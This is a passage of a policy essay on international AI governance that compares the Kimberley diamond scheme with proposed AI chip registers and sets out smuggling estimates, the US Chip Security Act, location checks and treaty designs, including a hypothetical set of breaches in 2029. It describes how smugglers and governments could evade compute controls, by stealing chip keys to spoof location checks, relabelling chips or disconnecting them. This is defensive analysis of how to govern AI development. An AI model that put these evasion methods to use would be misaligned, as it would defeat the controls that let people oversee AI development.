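The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebels or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. This definition shaped the scheme's response to Zimbabwe. In late 2008 the Zimbabwean army took over the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. A Kimberley team visited in 2009, and its interim report recommended suspension. The participants instead agreed on supervised exports, and in November 2011 they cleared several Marange mines to sell their stones. Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped expose the original trade in conflict diamonds, left the scheme a month later.

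The participants acted faster against the Central African Republic, where the problem fitted the definition. Rebels seized power there in March 2013, and the scheme suspended the country's exports two months later. It allowed some exports from approved districts from 2015 and lifted the remaining restrictions in November 2024. But a suspension stops the trade only if other countries catch smuggled stones. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*, a critique by several campaign and research groups, says that participants stopped only a handful of shipments from the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire while both were under embargo, and hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

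Russia produces far more, about 30 percent of the world's diamonds, and its government owns a third of Alrosa, the country's main diamond mining company. Revenue from the stones helps pay for the war in Ukraine, but certification excludes only diamonds that fund rebel groups, so Russian diamonds still qualify. The G7 countries began restricting imports of Russian diamonds on their own in 2024. As with unsafe airlines, countries with large markets could act without waiting for everyone to agree.

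Efforts to widen the definition have failed repeatedly. A meeting in Dubai in November 2025 ended without consensus, with vetoes "from all sides", according to campaigners. IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that the latest plenary, in New Delhi, closed on 4 December 2026 with the question still open. The participants could not agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia. They did agree on funding for the secretariat, its 2027 budget, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and Armenia as the chair for 2028. The dispute will continue under Ghana, which chairs the process in 2027.

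### How much the certificates achieved

Ahmed bin Sulayem, who heads Dubai's commodities trading hub and has chaired the process, argues for the scheme in *Indispensable integrity*. He writes that conflict diamonds made up an estimated 4 to 15 percent of the market before the scheme began and now make up less than 1 percent. However, the civil wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the certificates existed, so peace probably accounts for much of the fall. The scheme's narrow definition of conflict diamonds also keeps the figure low, because it excludes stones that finance a government's violence.

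The defence is stronger on legal authority. A certificate backed by national law lets a customs officer seize a parcel, which a company's voluntary code cannot do. Bin Sulayem also argues that getting 86 countries to take part requires slow consensus. He may be right that fewer would have joined a scheme able to overrule them, but the consensus rule now lets any participant block changes to a definition written for the wars of the 1990s.

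The critics' best argument is that a government earns money from the diamond exports it certifies, so reporting weaknesses in its own controls costs it revenue. Reviews are confidential, and diamond companies do not have to undergo independent audits. IMPACT, a Canadian group that left the scheme in December 2017 and contributed to the IPIS critique, has argued that the certificates give buyers false confidence. IPIS would rather require companies to investigate their own supply chains and undergo independent audits. Bin Sulayem replies that the industry already requires a written warranty with each sale, but the warranty is only the seller's own assurance.

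A chip agreement could combine the two approaches. Governments could give a register legal force, and independent inspectors could audit the companies that hold the chips.

### Why chips are easier to register than diamonds

| | Rough diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Mines in many countries, including small informal ones | A few designers, and factories mostly in Taiwan |
| Identity | No serial number | Serial numbers, and often a built-in cryptographic key |
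| Mixing | Origin is hard to prove once traders combine batches | Each chip stays distinct, though smugglers can change labels |
| Resale | Many small traders | Resellers, shell companies and cloud firms |
| Use from abroad | None | Anyone with an internet connection can rent computing time |
| Who profits from evasion | Armed groups, traders and some producing governments | Smugglers, buyers under export controls, and governments breaking a limit |

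AI chips are also bulkier than diamonds of the same value. India paid about $11 billion for 106 million carats of rough diamonds in 2025, or roughly $104 a carat. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 10,000 AI chips would cost $300 million. Mounted in eight-chip servers, they would weigh about 160 tonnes, while rough diamonds of the same value would weigh less than 600 kilograms. Unlike diamonds, the servers also need a great deal of electricity to be useful.

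Unlike diamonds, chips can be used remotely. A developer in another country can use a chip all day while it stays in an approved data centre in Malaysia, and a register that records only where chips are would not reveal this.

Missing a small share could also do more harm with AI chips than with diamonds. If 1 percent of the world's diamonds still finance rebels, that may be far less than before certification, but a hidden 1 percent of AI chips could be enough for a forbidden training run.

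### How many chips smugglers move

The most common estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 high-performance chips into China in 2024. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, whose author works for a company that sells compliance services, uses that figure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had given it in 2025 as the middle estimate in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

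Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest chip supplier, acknowledged smuggling before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The US Justice Department is also investigating. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that the hearing did not settle how many chips have been diverted.

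Prosecutions give firmer evidence about methods than about scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company. At $30,000 a chip, the case covers about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of the middle estimate for 2024 alone.

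### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States may soon have a law on tracing exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

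Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include them in the defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). But the leaders had not yet released the bill's text, and neither chamber had voted on the final version. The Chip Security Act is likely to pass but is not yet law.

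The March text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips. The department could choose among methods that include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group to which Nvidia belongs called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them.

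*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the act's March text and points to two weaknesses that matter for a treaty. The text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones, and it allows but does not require the department to keep a central record of chips and their users. The timetable is also slow, as the department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them.

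Even a stricter version would fall well short of an international register because it would cover only chips that leave the United States. A treaty would also have to cover chips in American data centres and those China makes for itself.

### Registering chips and recording sales

A chip register should begin at the factory. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and computing power as it packages the chip, along with the public half of the chip's cryptographic key if it has one. The private half stays inside and lets the chip prove its identity, so a smuggler could not disguise the chip just by changing its label.

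Manufacturers already keep serial numbers, but no international body collects them. Inspectors could check a manufacturer's chip count against its suppliers' records. For example, advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from three companies. A chipmaker that left 50,000 chips out of the register would have to explain where the memory for them went. As with the whaling returns, the comparison is useful only if the two record-keepers have different interests. If a Chinese chipmaker bought its memory from a Chinese company, inspectors would need access to the factories.

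A technical body could set a threshold of computing power above which new chips belong in the register, and revise it each year. Each revision would take effect unless a large majority of the parties objected, so no single chip-producing country could block an update.

After a chip is registered, the seller and buyer should each report every transfer, and its entry should change only when their reports match. The records should track individual chips rather than batches. They should also cover repairs and scrap, because an owner could otherwise declare a working chip broken and sell it secretly. A manufacturer could confirm that it had received the broken chip, or an inspector could watch it being destroyed.

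In late 2026, the record of who holds an AI chip largely stops at the first buyer. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that exporters and American officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export. Officials rely on a list of banned buyers, but a smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to identify it.

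Nvidia now requires neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to submit lists of customers and their computing needs before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information described in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia has not published the requirement. A treaty register could not depend on such lists alone, because Nvidia could change its policy at any time and would keep the data to itself.

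The American restrictions of November 2026 also cover remote use. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. If the rule uses the same scale as earlier US chip controls, on which an Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. A chip register could likewise record who rents any large block of chips, as well as who owns it.

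### Checking where a chip is

A server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away by cable. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. With servers in several places, officials can confirm that a chip is inside a permitted region without learning what the chip is doing.

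Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the chip's private key as the main weakness. Someone who extracts the key can put it in another device in the permitted region, and that device then answers location checks in the chip's place. CNAS warns that commercial security features need considerable strengthening before they can withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. So location checks should already help against ordinary smugglers, but a treaty cannot yet rely on them against a government.

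Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The software currently monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That would be about a tenth of a register of one million.

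Voltgrid News also cites a research centre's estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. They could easily tell a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but they could not reliably tell a chip in Singapore from one in the data centres just across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. A treaty with different rules for neighbouring countries would need inspectors near the border.

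The checks also need a rule for chips that stop replying. A smuggler who cannot fake a reply can disconnect the chip, which then looks the same as one that is broken or in storage. The register should therefore give the owner a short deadline to reconnect the chip or show it to an inspector. If the owner does neither, the chip should count as missing.

### Inspecting data centres and older chips

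Physical inspection can catch what software misses, but only if inspectors return. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors saw them there, the smuggler shipped them to China. A surprise second visit might have exposed this. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras to make sure that chips stay put after inspectors count them.

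Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of examining every chip. If 2 percent of the chips on a register are missing, 149 serial numbers picked at random from the whole register have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1 percent are missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. They should ask each chip to prove its identity with its key, so that an owner cannot show them a relabelled substitute. They also have to visit the sites at nearly the same time, or an owner could move chips from one site to the next.

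The sample shows that chips are missing but not where they went, and tracing them takes staff. According to the Atlantic Council article, the United States had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and inspections of this kind have historically covered less than 1 percent of goods. Nvidia also visits customers after delivery, but its inspectors work for the seller and have more reason than international inspectors would to overlook a good customer's missing chips.

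Chips sold before the register opened are the hardest to trace. The parties could set a deadline for owners to declare them, compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, and investigate the largest gaps first. Lawful owners would have little reason to hide chips, especially if manufacturers offered repairs and software updates only for registered ones. An amnesty might persuade private holders of smuggled chips to declare them, though not a government hiding chips for a forbidden project. Security features built into new chips cannot help trace those already sold, although some location software can run on older chips.

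The register will therefore be missing an unknown number of chips from the start. If 140,000 chips really disappeared in 2024, those alone would equal 2 percent of a register of seven million.

### What 20,000 missing chips could do

If 2 percent of the chips in a register of one million were unaccounted for, the 20,000 missing chips would together exceed a training cap of 2.5 × 10^25 operations in just over 36 days. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for compute accounting, which gives a combined total of about 6.9 × 10^23 a day. The chips would need about 30 megawatts of electricity, including cooling, which is noticeable but far less than the largest AI data centres use.

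This is the worst case, in which one developer has all the missing chips. Many would probably be broken, lost in transit or recorded wrongly. But the parties would still have to worry about small, scattered gaps. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could train a model together over long distances, so four such groups could use all 20,000.

A developer willing to wait 90 days would need only about 8,000 chips, or 0.8 percent of the register, to reach the cap. Even a tracing system that lost less than 1 percent of chips, the level that defenders of the Kimberley Process call a success, could miss enough for a forbidden run.

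### When the same model needs fewer chips

The tolerable gap also shrinks as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same result would need about one thirty-sixth of the computing power after two years.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
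| Operations for the same result | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^23 |
| Time needed with 20,000 chips | 36 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | 8,000 | 1,340 | 220 |
| Share of a one-million-chip register | 0.8% | 0.13% | 0.02% |

By the second year, inspectors would have to check about 13,000 randomly chosen chips, instead of a few hundred, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a gap large enough for a 90-day run. A chip stolen today would also become more useful each year, even as it aged.

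These figures depend on the sixfold rate continuing. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a 90-day run after two years would still need about 900 chips. A hidden project might also progress more slowly than the open industry, since its engineers would have fewer colleagues and less computing power for experiments. But newer chips are more powerful, so the register should report gaps in computing power as well as in chips.

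The parties could lower the training cap as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. At 220 chips, a forbidden project would fit in a few dozen servers and use about a third of a megawatt, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply. Accounting for chips can delay a secret project and make it more expensive, but the parties should use the first few years to develop checks that do not depend on finding every chip.

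A register can support an obligation to account for AI chips, and licensing authorities can use it to identify developers with enough computing power to need their attention. It can help enforce a development limit as long as forbidden training runs need thousands of chips, but it contributes little to incident reporting.

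## Proposed AI regimes that combine assistance, listing and trade measures

A chip register shows who holds the chips, but other rules have to settle who may buy them, who helps a government that has lost track of them, and what happens to a government that cheats. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking, and analyses only the mechanisms. Proposals for complete regimes differ most in the enforcing institution.

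### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues combined most of the civilian tools in one plan in 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, much as aviation auditors assess a country's safety authority instead of each of its airlines. To earn a certificate, a government would have to write the organisation's minimum standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. They suggest three kinds of licence:

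- A developer would need one for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations. It would tell its regulator beforehand how it planned to train the model, on what data and with which hardware.
- A company that used more than a set amount of compute for training would need one too, and would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
- A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one to operate. It could not serve unlicensed developers, and it would report customers who were training frontier models.

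Having an international organisation certify states helps keep company secrets from its staff, because only the home regulator inspects the company. But the organisation then learns about a company mainly from the government that gains most from that company's success. Trager and colleagues would partly address this by having auditors judge the results of a state's laws as well as the laws themselves, as the FATF does.

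Trade would depend on the certificate. Certified states would admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified states. A "no undercut" rule would then prevent a buyer turned away by one supplier from going to another.

In the stronger version of the plan, a state must write these trade restrictions into its law to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a treaty breaker because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this plan, a government would have to change its law and risk losing its certificate to avoid taking part. Trager and colleagues concede that this requirement could also make a collapse spread. If an important market left, the remaining states would have to restrict trade with it, and some might prefer to leave as well.

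The IAIO would offer monitoring as a service to states without technical staff. Its inspectors would check the companies, and each government would keep the power to fine or prosecute them. The organisation could also arrange training. After an aviation audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff on site, and other countries donated courses.

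The plan covers only civilian AI, which it defines as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work.

### Whether the trade bans would be legal

Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. Trade law lets governments restrict imports to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. Governments can also invoke the law's security exception. To decide whether a restriction was necessary, a panel would consider how important its purpose was, how much it contributed to that purpose, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available.

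Trager and colleagues consider the first point easy to satisfy and say the second and fourth depend on how governments design the controls. The import ban looks weakest on the fourth, because a ban on cars designed with a forbidden model would restrict far more trade than a ban on the model itself. A government defending the wider ban would have to explain why the narrower one was not enough.

The plan also benefits from the weight trade law gives to international standards. It could lose this benefit if, as Trager and colleagues suggest, a small group of states starts the regime and admits others later. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection standard for tuna as international, because states could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A founding group of AI states should therefore publish its entry conditions and admit any government that meets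 them.

### Later work on certification

Harack, Trager and several of their co-authors later studied verification and described checks on data centres. Until those checks are ready, an IAIO auditor could assess a regulator more easily than a training run.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) publicly grades national AI rules without a treaty behind it, sorting countries into tiers. For AI agents, the top tier requires rules, permissions, human oversight and traceability, along with some regulatory action, while the third tier requires only policy arrangements specific to agents. It also assesses whether countries recognise one another's certificates, investigate jointly and make decisions about foreign AI providers. An IAIO auditor would need to check much the same things, as well as how often a regulator acts, since one that has acted once may still ignore its country's largest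 developer.

The most serious criticism concerns the standards themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to make a far more capable AI reliably share human values. If this is right, a certificate would show that a government had applied its tests, but not that the tests could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. This matters less for today's civilian systems, where a regulator can already catch poor security or an undeclared training run.

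### Chips in return for safety commitments

The IAIO would use chips mainly as something to withhold. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare essay by the AI policy lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, makes them part of an offer. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use measures such as export controls on AI hardware to stop outsiders from undercutting these commitments.

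*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) follows the nuclear model more closely. It proposes an international agency that would monitor national rules on frontier AI, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny advanced chips to states without approved rules.

Either bargain should appeal to a country that wants AI but has no frontier developer, because it gives up little by accepting safety rules. A country planning to buy 10,000 chips for $300 million would have little reason to risk the purchase to save the $4.5 million that an incident office costs over three years. The United States would gain much less from an offer of chips that its own companies design. China might value the offer highly, but American officials would worry that the chips would strengthen a rival.

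An AI agreement also needs to enforce the suppliers' promises. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. Many of these states have long complained that the nuclear powers did not keep the promise on disarmament. States that accept limits on AI in return for chips could have a similar complaint if the suppliers keep developing frontier AI. The agreement should let recipients bring complaints about missed deliveries to the same committee that judges safety breaches.

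In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose intervening earlier in the supply chain. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines export controls and a chip registry with production quotas and hardware that needs a licence to run. They compare enforcement to income tax, which employers withhold from wages and auditors later recover if any is missing. Chip licences would work like withholding because they take effect before governments have to agree on a punishment. They acknowledge that the hardware still needs development.

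### Treaties to limit frontier development

Proposed treaties to stop or pause frontier training borrow more from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for an early draft of a moratorium.

The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let developers continue above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause the project if it judged the risks unacceptable. This gives the first decision to specialists instead of diplomats. But the institutes belong to governments, and the one closest to a project would probably face the most pressure to approve it.

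Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written much fuller compliance articles. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research that made it possible to build dangerous AI with less compute, since such research would undermine the compute limits.

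An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A dispute would go through these steps:

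1. A party tells another what worries it. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If doubts remain, the party can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. No state would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.
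3. If the Council finds a violation, it can reprimand the state, require more monitoring, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".
4. Protective actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state with credible evidence could take them without the Council's approval, but only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, it would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

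The fourth step goes well beyond the tools of environmental or financial treaties. The treaty also uses rewards. Members could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and governments could buy chips from their owners or subsidise electricity for owners who moved their chips to monitored sites. Whistleblowers and their families would have a right to protection abroad.

A party could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would still be subject to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to make sure that no state leaves with the means to build superintelligence. Finke builds on this treaty but recommends only four months' notice.

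Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they describe a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and chip tracking, then open secure channels and give each other advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow. The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second stage, but the two governments have not announced any arrangement for advance notice of training runs.

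### Martin and Kelly, and a UN-centred alternative

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint at the AI frontier is the rational choice for both countries. The second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), covers how the frontier could be governed.

If restraint is each country's best choice, a development limit is a less malign problem than it appeared in the cost test. In that test, a rich country gained 120 from cheating and expected its breach to do it 20 worth of harm. With no chance of being caught, it would do better to hold back only if it expected more than 120 worth of harm. A government that believed this would still want to watch its rival, because holding back alone might leave it exposed to both the danger and the rival's lead. The treaty could then rely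 more on verification and less on punishment. But a government that expected much less harm to itself would still be tempted to cheat, and nobody can calculate which government's estimate is right.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts from unequal development instead of rivalry at the frontier. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the IAIO plan. They call for a framework centred on the United Nations, with equal access to AI and a voice for all countries. They also criticise export controls, which they say have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. A regime built on this view would attract more developing countries than a chip embargo would, but it would give up much of the IAIO's leverage and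 have to rely more on assistance and shared standards.

Any of these regimes would need officials who could answer on behalf of their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither Washington nor Beijing has a fully mature system for governing frontier AI, and suggests that this may limit their talks before mistrust does. If several agencies share responsibility for AI, a government could find it hard to send even an acknowledgement within 36 hours.

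### How the designs compare

The table sets out how the main designs would use each tool. A dash marks a tool that is not central to the design.

| Design | Who gets help | Who is listed | Who loses trade | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | States that ask for monitoring or training | In effect, states without a certificate | The same states, in AI products and chips | The organisation certifies; governments enforce through their own trade laws | After an audit |
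| Chips-for-safety bargains | Members, through chips or shared benefits | – | States outside the bargain or without approved rules | Chip-exporting governments, in one version guided by an international agency | At the next shipment |
| Conditional safety treaty | – | – | – | A network of AI safety institutes | When an audit finds unacceptable risk |
| Superintelligence treaty | Members, through access to AI infrastructure | States that the Council reprimands | Non-members, and violators under sanctions | The United States and China together; any member may act alone as a last resort | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain, 24 hours to admit inspectors |

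The superintelligence treaty has the shortest deadlines partly because only two governments have to agree, but those are the two it most needs to restrain.

### Three breaches in March 2029

The IAIO and the superintelligence treaty differ most sharply, so this example compares how they would handle the same three breaches. Suppose both are in force in 2029 and the breaches come to light on 1 March. The treaty's deadlines are those of Scher and colleagues. For the IAIO, assume an audit takes two months, the state has three more months to correct its faults, and the board votes a month later, on 1 September. As in the earlier examples, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

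A small state without a regulator hosts 2,000 advanced chips, and a foreign company has rented all of them to train a model. The run will pass 10^24 operations in about two weeks. It would then need a licence under the IAIO plan and would break the treaty's ban.

The IAIO suits this case. The government asks for monitoring as a service on 2 March, and inspectors could start work within weeks. The government still has to pass a law that lets it stop the company, but if it does so by 1 August, it can get its certificate and keep its trade. The main risk is that a strict reading of the rules would cut off an uncertified state's trade before help arrived. A provisional certificate would solve this.

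The treaty works faster, requiring the government to acknowledge the concern by 2 March and explain itself by 6 March. If the United States and China approve an inspection that day, inspectors enter by 7 March, before the run reaches the limit. Neither country has much reason to protect the company unless it is American or Chinese. The chips are then moved to a monitored site, which removes the danger but may leave the state with no regulator and no data centre.

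**A middle power tolerates smuggling.** Its customs officers have ignored resellers who sent 5,000 registered chips to unknown buyers. Together, those chips could perform more than 10^24 operations in about six days.

IAIO auditors confirm the failure by 1 May. The government has until 1 August to prosecute resellers and check shipments, and it has good reason to do both if its economy depends on foreign chips and customers. If it does nothing, the board withdraws its certificate on 1 September, and other members' laws cut off its trade without a further vote. That threat would probably help curb future smuggling, but it comes too late to prevent use of the missing chips, which could have done about 3 × 10^25 operations by then, some thirty times the licensing threshold.

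Under the treaty, inspectors could reach the resellers' warehouses by 7 March, while the evidence was still recent. But both Council members have to approve the visit. If the middle power is a close ally of one of them, or the chips went to a laboratory in one of their countries, that member can block it. Other governments could still restrict trade on their own, as the G7 did with Russian diamonds.

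In one scenario, a whistleblower reports that a leading power, one of the two Council members, is secretly training a model on 50,000 chips in a military laboratory. The training run passes 10^24 operations in about 14 hours.

The IAIO does not cover the laboratory, so the country keeps its certificate and its trade. If a private company were running the project for commercial use, the rules would apply, but the country's own regulator would investigate first.

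The treaty covers it. The suspected power acknowledges the concern on 2 March, and on 6 March it says that the chips are running logistics software. In those five days, the laboratory could have done more than eight times the permitted training. The other power asks for an inspection, but the suspected power vetoes it, which stops the joint procedure.

The accuser can still use its own intelligence and impose sanctions, and it could claim that the evidence justified sabotage or an attack. The Council would review such an action, but the accuser could veto any finding against itself. Two nuclear powers could therefore go from a refused inspection to sanctions, and then to force, without any neutral body establishing what was in the laboratory.

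Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI treaty could use the same rule only with a larger council, because excluding both sides from a council of two would leave nobody to vote.

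### Objections and replies

Critics could fairly call several of these designs cartels, because states that already have chips and frontier developers would decide who else could have them. In the superintelligence treaty, the Council could amend the text for every party, while parties outside the Council could only make recommendations. A state that accepted a limit of 10^24 operations could later be bound by a lower one without having voted on it.

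Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty reflects the existing distribution of power, and that it can change quickly because few states have to approve a revision. The Council could also admit new members and invite other states to its discussions, and its members would pay the regular budget. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for whichever states have the most advanced AI industries at the time, alongside seats for other states and civil society. These arguments justify giving the leading powers a large say, since the regime would fail without them, but not binding other states to amendments those states have rejected. A better rule would let the Council adjust technical thresholds within agreed bounds and require wider consent for any other change.

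The veto is harder to remove, because neither leading power is likely to join a treaty that lets others order inspections of its military sites. Scher and colleagues try to make the veto less damaging by having both countries run their own verification, with full access to the technical body's data. They also mention a more radical option, in which new chips would need regular approval from several parties to keep working. A state that refused an inspection could then lose the use of its chips. Finke describes a similar arrangement, in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but assumes it will not be available.

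Such locks would solve the collective action problem, since governments would have to act to keep chips running rather than to stop them. But they would also let each power shut down its rival's banks and hospitals in an unrelated crisis. They would have no effect on hidden chips made without locks. Governments could test the idea first at a shared research centre, where a mistaken shutdown would do little harm.

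The main objection to the IAIO is that it exempts military AI. Trager and colleagues reply that private companies do most frontier development, that they expect serious risks to appear there first, and that military arms control will take longer. Governments could meanwhile use civilian rules to test methods that they might later apply to their armed forces. Starting with civilian rules was sensible in 2023 and is still easier, but it becomes much less safe if the regime adds a development limit, because a military exemption would undermine that limit.

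The IAIO could narrow the gap without inspecting weapons. The United Nations science brief lists the amount of computing power and how much of it is used for training among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. A certificate could require each state to declare both figures for its armed forces. If a leading power refused, the other members could withhold its certificate without proving that it was hiding a project.
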